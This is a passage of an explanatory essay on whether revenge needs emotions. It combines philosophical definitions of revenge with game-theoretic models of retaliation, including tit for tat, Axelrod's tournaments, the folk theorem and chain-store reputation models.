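# Does revenge need emotions? Retaliation as a rational strategy in people, organisms and artificial agents

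## What is revenge, and what would it mean for it to need emotions?

Revenge means harming someone in return for a harm they have done. People tend to attribute it to anger because it usually takes effort or risk and does not undo the original harm. Philosophers have mostly discussed it while developing theories of punishment. Economists and biologists have studied it using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes also depend on what others choose. Their work suggests that retaliation can serve a purpose, mainly by discouraging further attacks, and that an agent without anger might retaliate too. It does not settle whether calculation replaces anger as the explanation of revenge or only explains why anger exists. The answer also affects how to understand retaliation by organisms and computer programs that nobody thinks are angry.

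### The taking game

A small game shows the difficulty. Two players, A and B, meet once. A moves first and can either take 4 units of something, such as money, from B or leave B alone. If A takes the units, B can accept the loss or hit back. If B hits back, B loses 1 more unit and A loses 6, but B does not recover what A took.

| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0 | 0 |
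| A takes, B lets it go | 4 | −4 |
| A takes, B hits back | −2 | −5 |

A payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a player, and each player chooses the highest one available. We can solve such a game by working backwards from the last move. Once A has taken, B gets −4 by letting it go and −5 by retaliating, so B lets it go. A can foresee this, so A takes, because taking is then worth 4 to A and refraining is worth 0.

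B would be better off if A expected retaliation. Suppose B announces in advance that B will hit back. If A believes this, A expects −2 from taking and refrains, so B keeps everything without having to hit back. A does not have to be certain. If A puts the chance of retaliation at *p*, taking brings A 4(1 − *p*) − 2*p* on average, or 4 − 6*p*, which is negative when *p* is above two-thirds. But the announcement does not change the payoffs in the table. Once A has taken, B still gets −4 by doing nothing and −5 by hitting back, and A knows this.

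A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. A strategy is a full plan, so B's has to cover what B would do if A takes, even if A never does. In one Nash equilibrium of this game, A takes and B plans to let it go. In another, A refrains and B plans to hit back. A would lose 2 by switching to taking, and B would gain nothing by switching to a milder plan, because B never has to carry out the plan if A refrains.

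That outcome depends on B threatening a move it would not want to make. A credible threat is one that the person making it would want to carry out if it failed to deter, so B's threat is not credible. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every planned move would still be worth making if its moment came. In this game, the only such equilibrium is for A to take and B to let it go.

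Thomas Hobbes reached a similar conclusion in the seventeenth century. *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment* (Rosebury, 2009) quotes him as calling revenge taken without regard to future benefit a glorying in another's hurt, "tending to no end". Yet people in B's position do hit back. Either the table leaves out something they care about, or real encounters include something the game lacks, such as a later meeting.

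### Same blow, different reasons

Retaliation here means harming someone because they harmed you, whatever the motive. Strategic retaliation is retaliation chosen for its effects, such as deterring the next attack. A taste for revenge is a preference for harming those who have wronged you, held for its own sake. If A harms B and B hits back to keep A away in future, the retaliation is strategic. If B would hit back even knowing that A was leaving the country for good and that nobody would hear of it, B has a taste for revenge. Someone who saw only the blow could not tell which motive B had, and B might well have both.

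In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, a philosophical paper on the evolution of revenge, Wiegman distinguishes an agent's motive from the function for which that motive evolved. Anger may have spread among our ancestors because it brought some benefit, usually thought to be deterrence, even if angry people don't have that benefit in mind. A good strategic explanation for anger is therefore not evidence that angry people are thinking strategically.

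### Is emotion part of the definition?

Robert Nozick thought that emotion is part of what revenge is. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he wrote that revenge involves "a particular emotional tone, pleasure in the suffering of another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice*, 2014). He contrasted this with retribution, the punishment that a wrongdoer deserves, which either needs no emotional tone or has a different one, pleasure at justice being done. Nozick also thought that revenge is personal, while anyone with the proper standing can exact retribution. Unlike retribution, revenge can answer a hurt that was not a wrong, and it need not follow a general rule or be proportionate.

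Two cases that are plainly revenge count against the part about pleasure. In *Revenge and Victim Justice*, a doctoral thesis that defends revenge, Barton (1996) imagines a man whose family presses him to avenge a sister on a former friend, and who hates every minute of it. Rosebury describes a mother who wants her child's murderer to stop existing, takes no pleasure in killing him and does not care what he feels.

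Barton also cites laboratory evidence, which is less conclusive. In studies from around 1960, volunteers chose how strong an electric shock to give another person, who was an actor faking pain. Angering the volunteers raised the shocks only a little, from about level 4 to level 6. So people do not generally enjoy hurting others. But Nozick's claim is most plausible for the suffering of someone who has wronged you, and the findings Barton reports on this tend to support him, since volunteers became more aggressive when a person who had angered them showed signs of pain. Barton replies that the anger alone could account for this, or that what avengers feel is relief, or satisfaction at a duty done. The studies do not show which explanation is right. The imagined cases are a stronger objection, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

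Anger is a more promising candidate than pleasure for the emotion that revenge might need. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defined anger as an impulse, accompanied by pain, to take conspicuous revenge for a conspicuous and unjustified slight against oneself or one's friends. He held that anger is always directed at a particular person, not at people in general. He also thought it brings some pleasure, because people aim only at what they think they can achieve, and the prospect of getting even is pleasant.

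This definition implies that whoever is angry wants revenge. It doesn't make anger essential to revenge, although writers often cite it as if it did, just as defining thirst as a desire to drink doesn't imply that only thirsty people drink. Cherry (2023), in *Feeling Revengeful*, denies that anger and the desire for revenge require each other. On her account, feeling revengeful can involve several different mental and emotional states, possibly including anger, and an angry person can act on the anger without taking revenge.

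Rosebury's definition requires resentment but not pleasure. He proposes that an act of revenge is a deliberate injury that someone commits out of resentment at an injury to themselves or to a person whose injury they resent. The avenger's state can be anything "from icy calm to frenzied rage". This definition is probably close to ordinary usage. It allows a calm person to take revenge, but not someone who has no feelings about the injury.

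Stainton's *Revenge* (2006) looks instead at the avenger's reasons. He uses the example of tit for tat, a rule for repeated games: cooperate with a partner who cooperates, and harm one who harms you. Stainton argues that someone who follows the rule because it brings the best long-run result is deterring the other player rather than taking revenge, even if they feel aggrieved at every betrayal and relish the other's losses. Having the emotions is therefore not enough for revenge, since they are not this player's reason for hitting back.

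He is more hesitant about whether anger is necessary. He thinks that the right kind of anger prompts revenge but need not last, since otherwise the saying that revenge is a dish best served cold would be a contradiction. He also doubts that anyone can specify the right kind of anger except as the kind that goes with seeking revenge, which makes the definition circular. He proposes that an avenger must have the concept of revenge and aim at exactly that. On this view, frogs and fish could never take revenge, and nations could do so only in a loose sense.

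Rosebury says that a pedantically proportionate "tit for tat" counts as revenge, citing a Laurel and Hardy film in which two shopkeepers take turns wrecking each other's goods. This conflicts with Stainton's view less than it seems to, because both writers classify cases by the agent's motive. The shopkeepers resent each other, while Stainton's player is concerned with a long-run score.

### Can revenge be rational?

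Barton comes closest to an unemotional conception of revenge. He defines it as personal retributive punishment, in which the victim, or someone close to the victim, punishes the offender because the offender deserves it. Avengers typically feel indignation and anger, but his definition does not require either. They can also weigh the drawbacks of revenge, for instance by having a policy of retaliating only when those drawbacks are small. But Barton rules out a purely instrumental motive. A parent who punishes a child only to stop a dangerous game is not taking revenge, even if the game has already hurt the parent.

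His main opponent is the social theorist Jon Elster, who argued in a 1990 article that revenge cannot be rational for the individual. Elster held that rational choice depends on future outcomes, while revenge by definition brings costs and risks but no benefits, so sensible people let past wrongs go. Alan Hamlin replied in 1991 that a past offence can be a condition for revenge without being the whole reason for it. A court punishes a thief both because he stole and to deter theft, and an avenger can combine the two reasons as well.

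Hamlin's answer is sound, but it doesn't apply to B, because the taking game ends with B's move and there is no later theft to deter. Barton replies that retribution is itself one of the avenger's goals and lies in the future like any other goal, and this does apply to B. *Revenge is sweet* (2020) defends a related view, that revenge is a personal good and that pursuing it for oneself always provides a reason to act. If that is right, −5 understates B's payoff from hitting back. Whether the extra is more than the 1 that B loses by hitting back would depend on B.

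The disagreement is largely about what counts as a payoff. Elster stipulates that revenge is rational only if it brings material gain, and the table is correct if only material payoffs count. In game theory more generally, players are rational if they choose well given what they want, and a player may want the other to suffer. A taste for revenge is therefore compatible with rational choice, and showing that an avenger was rational does not show that the avenger was unemotional.

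### Three claims in one sentence

"Revenge needs emotions" can be a claim about the word "revenge", namely that harm done without a particular feeling, such as resentment or anger, does not count as revenge. Nozick's version of this claim fails and Rosebury's is defensible, but it is hard to see what could settle the matter, because competent speakers use the word differently. Rosebury points out that Barton reserves "revenge" for responses to a moral wrong, while the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke uses it for payback for an injury simply as an injury and keeps "vengeance" for the moral kind. The choice of definition does not affect how anyone behaves, so a reader who thinks that revenge without resentment is a contradiction can say "retaliation" instead and ask the remaining questions unchanged.

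The claim that revenge needs emotions can also mean that emotion is what in fact moves agents to retaliate. This causal claim needs evidence, and it may be true of some agents and false of others. Wiegman contrasts payback motives such as anger and resentment, which push people to strike without fully weighing what they could lose, with aggression for gain, such as an assault during a robbery. He also notes that tit for tat needs no spite in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better in any single round by defecting (not cooperating), so self-interest is enough to motivate answering one defection with another. In the taking game, however, B has to pay extra to hit back.

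Another claim is that nobody would believe threats of revenge without emotion. Elster asked why anyone would believe a rational person who threatened revenge, and in the taking game A has no reason to believe B if B cares only about the payoffs in the table. B's threat is more believable if he is known to lose his temper. This is the idea behind treating emotions as commitment devices, which make an agent carry out a threat it would later prefer to drop. But saying that believable threats *need* emotion goes further than saying that emotion helps. It implies that nothing else could make B's threat believable, including the prospect of further dealings with A or some way for B to bind himself in advance to retaliate.

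The claim about causes could be true even if the claim about threats is false. People might retaliate in anger when calm calculation would have led them to strike the same blow and made their threat just as believable. Emotion would then cause the retaliation without being needed for deterrence. The following sections mainly address these two claims, about what moves agents to retaliate and what makes others expect it, and only occasionally discuss the meaning of the word "revenge".

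Both also depend on what counts as an emotion. Nozick's pleasure and Aristotle's pain are felt. A functional emotion is an internal state that shapes behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the agent feels anything. Such a state might make an agent strike back at whoever harmed it, keep it retaliating as its own losses grow, and fade after an apology. Whether the emotion is felt hardly matters for deterrence. A loses 6 if B hits back, whatever B feels, and is deterred if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so. So even if believable threats required something like anger, they would require only its effect on B's behaviour and some way for A to find out about it.

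## When does hitting back pay in a lasting relationship?

The taking game ends with B's move, so B has no later dealings with A to protect. Neighbours, business partners and rival firms usually meet again, and how one of them responds to a harm can affect what the other does next. Even someone who cares only about their own payoffs can then gain more from retaliating than they lose.

Game theorists mostly study this question with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, then learn what the other did. In this table, A's payoff comes first.

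| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it earns more whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round's payoff counts relative to this round's. At δ = 0.9, 3 units in the next round are worth 2.7 now. A low δ can mean that the players are impatient or that they will probably not meet again. The players must also not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, because neither could punish the other afterwards. Nothing they did in the second-to-last round could change that, so they would defect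 then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Permanent punishment

The harshest simple rule is grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Suppose both players follow it. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

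3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. If the next round counts at least half as much as this one, the threat is enough to sustain cooperation.

The threat is also credible. Once the punishment has started, each player expects the other to defect, and the best response to a defector is to defect. The victim doesn't need anger or any other special motive to keep punishing, because cooperating alone would earn 0 instead of 1. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2.

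Temporary punishment can also deter defection. Suppose that after a defection both players defect for two rounds and then start cooperating again. The offender gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so the punishment deters if 2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62. With these payoffs, a single round of mutual defection would never be quite enough, because a loss of 2 in the next round counts for less than a gain of 2 now.

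### Tit for tat

A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. When two such players meet, they cooperate throughout. The most tempting departure is to defect once and then cooperate while the partner retaliates. This gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so it brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 2. Defecting forever brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2, as with grim trigger. Tit for tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium against itself only if δ is at least 2/3.

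A player may do better by not carrying out the threat to retaliate. Suppose B defects once and both players follow tit for tat from then on. A retaliates while B returns to cooperation, then B retaliates while A cooperates, and they keep alternating. Starting with the first retaliation, A receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). If A had let the defection pass, both would have cooperated and A would have received 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ). Retaliating is worth it for A only if 5/(1 − δ²) ≥ 3/(1 − δ), which requires δ ≤ 2/3.

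For every situation a player can be in, the table compares following the rule with breaking it once and following it afterwards.

| What happened last round | Tit for tat requires you to | Your payoffs if you follow it | Your payoffs if you depart once | Following pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3… | 5, 0, 5, 0… | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| Only your partner defected | defect | 5, 0, 5, 0… | 3, 3, 3, 3… | δ ≤ 2/3 |
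| Only you defected | cooperate | 0, 5, 0, 5… | 1, 1, 1, 1… | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| Both defected | defect | 1, 1, 1, 1… | 0, 5, 0, 5… | δ ≤ 1/4 |

No value of δ satisfies all four conditions, so tit for tat is never subgame perfect with these payoffs. An online lecture, Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect*, gives a single value of δ at which it is. Such a value exists when the two thresholds in the table are equal. For example, if cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*, both thresholds equal *c*/*b*.

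Tit for tat has the same weakness as B's threat in the taking game. Any player patient enough to be deterred by the threat would rather forgive than carry it out, unless their patience is exactly 2/3. A victim who retaliates anyway must have some other reason, and anger could be one. But not every retaliatory rule has this weakness. Grim trigger deters the same players, and they would want to carry out its threat.

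### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and matched each program against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score of the 14 entries in the first tournament. It also won the second tournament against a field of 63 entries, when Axelrod no longer told players how long the matches would be.

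Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to five properties. The program was never the first to defect, retaliated when its opponent defected, returned to cooperation when the opponent did, did not try to outscore the opponent, and was simple enough to understand.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of the 63 entries to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31%. Tit for tat was therefore the most likely winner, but with different random draws Axelrod might well have announced a different result.

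The other entries also suited tit for tat. Entrants knew how the first tournament had ended, and many wrote programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with it. On average, the programs cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, none of the original entries finished higher than sixteenth. Most of the leaders had been developed through machine learning, and some of these did well partly by exploiting weak opponents. The tournaments are good evidence that a readiness to retaliate does well among reciprocators, but weaker evidence for answering every defection with exactly one defection.

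### Mistakes and forgiveness

Real partners sometimes defect by accident or misread what the other did, and this is where tit for tat does worst. Suppose both players use it and A once defects by mistake:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | defects (by mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| B | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

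Each player retaliates for the other's last defection, so the two take turns defecting until one makes another mistake. While they do, they average 2.5 per round instead of 3. A second mistake can restore cooperation or lead to constant mutual defection. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the four possible outcomes of a round become equally common in the long run and the average falls to 2.25. Grim trigger is even more fragile, since a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

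In the rerun of Axelrod's tournament, Knight and colleagues also gave every move a 1% chance of being flipped. Tit for tat lost its lead and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth and could break out of alternating defections. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because many entrants would have prepared for mistakes if the rules had included them.

One way to end a feud is to forgive at random. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes such rules by the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates and the probability of cooperating after the partner defects (forgiveness). For tit for tat, these are 1 and 0. Generous tit for tat keeps the first at 1 but raises forgiveness above 0, so sooner or later one player cooperates after a defection and the feud stops.

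A player who forgives too often can be exploited, and the payoffs determine how much forgiveness is safe. Suppose a player forgives with probability *q* and the partner is very patient, with δ close to 1. A partner who defects once gains 2, then loses 3 if the player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. The threat of retaliation still deters defection if 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, so *q* can be at most 1/3. At this limit, an accidental defection leads to an average of two retaliations before one of the players forgives.

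Mistakes also reduce how much forgiveness is safe. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* derives a limit for a game in which players take turns and can give up *c* so that the other gains *b*. If a share ε of moves goes wrong, a player who has just cooperated can forgive a defection with probability at most 1 − *c*/((1 − 2ε)*b*). When *b* is three times *c*, that limit is about 66% if 1% of moves go wrong and 58% if 10% do. The limit falls because mistakes blur the difference between how a player treats cooperators and defectors, and defection is deterred by that difference.

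Other rules make retaliation brief or slow to start. *The Condition for Generous Trust* describes Forgiver, a rule under which a player retaliates once and then cooperates again, whatever the other did in the meantime. In the simulations of *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, more than half the population used Forgiver whenever cooperation had become established. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* discusses tit for two tats as a defence against accidental feuds, since a player using it retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner can exploit this delay by defecting in every other round, which never provokes retaliation and averages 4 points a round.

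### Punishment that costs the punisher

Defecting against a defector protects the player who does it, but hitting back in the taking game only adds to B's losses in that round. Hitting back can still be worthwhile if the game is repeated. Suppose A and B play it repeatedly, and both expect A to refrain normally. If A takes, they expect B to hit back and A to refrain again afterwards. If B ever fails to hit back, they expect A to take in every later round and B never to hit back again.

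If B hits back after A takes, B loses 1 point more in that round than by doing nothing. But if B does nothing, A will keep taking, and B will lose 4 points in every later round. Hitting back is therefore the better choice if 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/5, where δ is the discount factor. A then has no reason to take, since B will hit back and leave A with −2 instead of 0. The threat to hit back, which isn't credible in a single meeting, is therefore credible in a lasting relationship, even if B gives the future little weight and feels nothing about the injury.

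This example illustrates a general idea, that players punish because something worse happens to them if they don't. Early proofs relied on a chain of such threats, in which players punish an offender, then anyone who didn't help punish the offender, then anyone who didn't help punish that person, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that these threats can fail when players discount the future. In one of their examples, the punisher gets −2 in each round of punishment while the offender gets 0. The punisher must therefore be threatened with a longer punishment than the offender's, and enforcing that one requires a longer one still, but rounds far in the future count for too little to sustain these ever-longer threats.

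In their solution for two players, any departure from the agreed behaviour triggers a punishment. For a fixed number of rounds, each player holds the other down to the lowest payoff they can force on them, and then both return to the agreed behaviour. If either player departs from the punishment, it starts again, so a player who shirks only delays that return.

With three or more players, it may be impossible for everyone to punish everyone else at once. Fudenberg and Maskin's strategy instead gives those who carried out the punishment a slightly higher payoff afterwards. This works only if the group can reward one member without rewarding the offender equally. The method fails in their example of three players who always receive identical payoffs.

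Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, had shown that such plans can be described more simply, by a path that the players normally follow and one punishment path for each player. A player's punishment path follows any deviation by that player, whether it was the original offence or a refusal to punish someone else. An optimal penal code punishes each offender with the equilibrium that is worst for that offender, so if it cannot deter a deviation, no other credible threat can.

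### What the folk theorem allows

These constructions prove the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published it. The theorem covers every combination of average payoffs that the players could produce together and that gives each player more than the others could force them down to. For each such combination, some subgame perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields those payoffs if the players are patient enough. With three or more players, the theorem also requires the condition about separate rewards. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) contrasts this with single meetings, in which rational players can reach only the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium.

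In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting. Mutual cooperation at 3 each is therefore possible, but so is an arrangement in which A defects every other round while B always cooperates. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B keeps cooperating because A would otherwise defect permanently, leaving B with at most 1 per round. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ.

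The usual objection to explaining retaliation by repeated games is that almost any behaviour can be an equilibrium, so the theory does not predict whether, when or how hard people will retaliate. It also allows threats that protect an exploiter just as it allows threats that protect a victim.

The most common reply is that evolution or learning favors some equilibria over others. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations playing repeated games. Members tended to copy those who earned more and occasionally switched to a random strategy. Many populations of 100 with rare random switches stayed at low payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 1,000 with a 1% switching rate and strategies that respond to the last round reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried.

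In Nowak's model, clusters of players using retaliatory rules like tit for tat can take over a population of defectors. Cooperation then typically breaks down when these players drift towards leniency, which makes defection profitable again. Large populations have a greater variety of strategies, which slows this drift. Retaliation thus keeps cooperation going in the model, although the outcome also depends on population size and how often players experiment.

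Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, classified equilibria by the actions that players use when they meet others with the same strategy. In simulations of a game with three levels of cooperation, equilibria in which players used few actions arose more often and resisted invasion better. This result doesn't favour retaliation in particular, since players who always defect also use only one action.

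So the objection is partly right. Repeated games show that patient, self-interested players can have good reason to retaliate, but not that a particular pair will retaliate rather than put up with abuse. Which they do may depend on history, custom or temperament, and anger could play a role even where retaliation would be in their interest without it.

### Agreeing to forgive

Another objection, which game theorists call the problem of renegotiation, is that partners can agree to call off a punishment. Under grim trigger, both players get 1 per round after a defection, though they could still get 3 each by cooperating. Both would therefore gain from agreeing to forget the defection and start again. But if they expect to make such an agreement, the threat of punishment deters neither of them, and a player can defect, apologise and defect again.

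The problem also arises in the repeated taking game. When A has taken and B is about to hit back, A would be better off by 6 and B by 1 if they agreed that B would not hit back.

Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin answered the objection in 1989 by looking for equilibria in which the players never share an interest in abandoning the punishment. They can avoid such a shared interest by making the punishment benefit the victim. In the prisoner's dilemma, the offender can do penance by cooperating for one round while the victim defects. The victim gets 5 and the offender 0, and then both cooperate again. If the offender refuses, the penance is still due in the next round.

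Defecting gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so the rule deters it if δ is at least 2/3. An offender who refuses penance gets 1 now instead of 0, but 0 in the next round instead of 3, so accepting is better if δ is at least 1/3. The victim would never agree to skip the penance, because the victim gets 5 during it and would get only 3 without it. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) adapts Farrell and Maskin's construction to games in which one player sends messages to another, again with a punishment phase of limited length followed by normal play.

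In the round after an offence, the victim defects and the offender cooperates under both tit for tat and penance. In the next round, an offender playing tit for tat retaliates against the retaliation, while one playing penance accepts that the two are even and keeps cooperating. This change makes the threat of retaliation credible and also ends feuds that start by accident. Penance requires both players to agree on who offended, though, and people in a long quarrel often disagree about that.

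Penance does not help in cases like the taking game, where hitting back only destroys, because B gains nothing from the blow. B's best answer to a proposed truce is to ask why A would keep it. If A is likely to read forgiveness as permission to take again, B loses more by agreeing than the 1 unit lost by hitting back. If A would treat the truce as a single exception, forgiving is better for both. How credible threats remain when partners can negotiate therefore depends on what they believe about each other after an offence, and the payoffs alone do not determine those beliefs.

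### How hard to hit

To deter an offence, retaliation only has to make the offender lose more than they gained. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an offender gains 2 by defecting and the victim loses 3, so inflicting the same loss in return is enough to deter a patient offender. If victims notice only half of all offences, retaliation has to be about twice as severe to have the same effect. Severe retaliation is more harmful where accidents are common, because some of it falls on people who meant no harm.

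Many societies have set rules for retaliation. In *Revenge and Retaliation*, Fon and Parisi (2005) compare two that they find in ancient law. Under proportional retaliation, victims decide how hard to hit back, but if they do more harm than they suffered, the original attacker may strike again to make up the difference. Under fixed retaliation, as in "an eye for an eye", victims may never do more harm than they suffered.

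In their model, each party chooses a level of aggression between 0 and 1, *s*₁ for the stronger party and *s*₂ for the weaker. The stronger party's payoff is *bs*₁ − *as*₂² and the weaker party's is *cs*₂ − *as*₁², where *a* is greater than *b* and *b* is greater than *c*. Each party's benefit rises in proportion to its own aggression, while the damage it suffers rises with the square of the other's. Without rules, each party does best to choose full aggression whatever the other does, and both lose as a result.

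Either rule changes the calculation, because an attacker can expect to get back as much as they give. Under fixed retaliation the first to attack chooses the level of harm for both sides: *b*/2*a* if the stronger party starts and *c*/2*a* if the weaker one does. Under proportional retaliation the harm ends up at *b*/2*a* whoever starts, since the stronger party can answer a mild attack with a harsher one and accept the correction. If *a* = 1, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.6, the payoffs are:

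| | Stronger party | Weaker party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Either rule, stronger party attacks first | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Proportional, weaker party attacks first | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Fixed, weaker party attacks first | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The two rules produce the same total, and both do far better than unlimited revenge, but fixed retaliation favours whoever moves first, while proportional retaliation favours the stronger party. Fon and Parisi suggest that the historical shift from proportional to fixed retaliation was therefore about who gained rather than overall efficiency. Proportional retaliation can also prevent some conflicts. If *b* is more than twice *c*, a weaker party expects to lose by attacking first, and so leaves the stronger one alone. Under the fixed rule, attacking first always brings a gain.

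The model describes a single conflict and assumes that hitting back is itself worth something to the victim. Fon and Parisi attribute this benefit to an evolved taste for revenge or to a social norm that makes honour depend on retaliating. Their rules restrain people who already want to hit back. A victim without that wish would need another reason to strike, such as expecting to deal with the attacker again or, in some of the ancient societies they discuss, avoiding the disgrace that fell on a relative who failed to avenge a killing.

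## Why hit back when there is nothing left to gain?

The threats that sustain cooperation in a lasting relationship fail if everyone knows which round is the last. Yet it seems sensible for someone who faces a long line of challengers to punish the first few to deter the rest, even if the line has a known end.

### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated this conflict in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) with a story about a chain that has a shop in each of 20 towns. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells it in detail. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the rival earns 1 elsewhere. If the rival enters, the chain can either share the market, in which case each earns 2, or start a price war, in which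 case both earn 0.

Fighting looks like a good investment. If the chain fights the first seven rivals and this frightens off the next nine, it has earned 45 with four towns still to go. Sharing the market in all 20 towns would earn it only 40.

Working backwards from the last town leads to the opposite conclusion. A price war there would cost the chain 2, and there would be no later rivals to deter, so the chain would share the market. The last rival knows this and should enter, even if the chain has fought all 19 earlier rivals. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot protect the twentieth, so the chain shares the nineteenth market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, every rival enters and the chain never fights, and adding more towns does not change this.

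Selten called this mismatch between the theory and plausible behaviour a paradox, and thought explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players should instead estimate how likely each later move is, as they would in any other decision. A rival who had watched 19 price wars might reasonably expect another. Other economists kept the assumption that players are fully rational but dropped the assumption that rivals know for certain what the chain wants.

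### A one per cent doubt

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a defender who faces a series of entrants, one in each market. The defender is usually calculating and loses by fighting, but the entrants think there is a small probability, *p*, that the defender is tough and would rather fight than give in. The defender knows which type it is.

| What happens | Entrant | Calculating defender | Tough defender |
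|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| Entrant enters, defender gives in | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, defender fights | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here *b* is between 0 and 1, and *a* is greater than 1. Kreps and Wilson found that when *n* markets are left, including the current one, an entrant stays out if *p* is greater than *b*ⁿ and enters if *p* is smaller.

The rule follows from working backwards again. An entrant who expects a fight with probability *f* gets *b* − *f* on average, and so stays out if *f* is greater than *b*. In the last market only a tough defender fights, so *f* equals *p* and the entrant stays out if *p* is greater than *b*.

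With two markets left, a calculating defender may fight to scare off the last entrant. Suppose *p* is less than *b*, so that the last entrant will enter unless something raises *p*. If calculating defenders always fought, a fight would be no evidence of toughness and the last entrant would still enter. If they never fought, a fight would prove toughness, so they would gain by fighting. In equilibrium they therefore fight sometimes, just often enough that a fight raises the probability of toughness to *b*, where the last entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. Since tough defenders always fight, Bayes' rule puts the probability of toughness after a fight at *p*/*f*, where *f* is the overall probability of a fight. Setting this equal to *b* gives *f* = *p*/*b*. The entrant with two markets left stays out if *f* is greater than *b*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *b*².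 Each further market multiplies the threshold by *b* again.

If *b* is 1/2, the threshold is 50% in the last market, 25% with two left, 1.6% with six left and 0.8% with seven left. A 1% doubt therefore keeps entrants out while seven or more markets remain, and the first entry comes when six are left. This is what an entrant could expect at that doubt:

| Markets left | Chance of a fight | Entrant's average payoff from entering |
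|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% | −0.50 |
| 7 | 64% | −0.14 |
| 6 | 32% | 0.18 |

With 100 markets, 94 entrants stay out and a calculating defender earns 94*a*. If the entrants had no doubt at all, the defender would earn nothing.

The size of the doubt matters little. A doubt of one in a thousand keeps entrants out until nine markets remain, and a doubt of one in a million keeps them out until 19 remain. What entrants could gain or lose matters more. If *b* is 0.9, so that a fight costs them little compared with what they could gain, a 1% doubt keeps them out only until 43 markets remain.

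Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, got a similar result by giving entrants a different doubt. The defender certainly loses by fighting, but entrants think it might be following a fixed rule of fighting every time. Suppose entry is worth 1 to an entrant if unopposed and 0 if fought, and staying out is worth at least 0.75. If entrants at first see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the defender is following the rule, a defender who always fights will face at most four entries, however many markets there are. If they see a one-in-a-billion chance, it will face at most 14.

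### Imitating someone who does not calculate

Reputation works in these models only if later challengers can see what happened to earlier ones and the defender cares enough about the future. In Kreps and Wilson's game, a calculating defender gives in at the first entry if its discount factor is below 1/(*a* + 1), which is 1/3 when *a* is 2.

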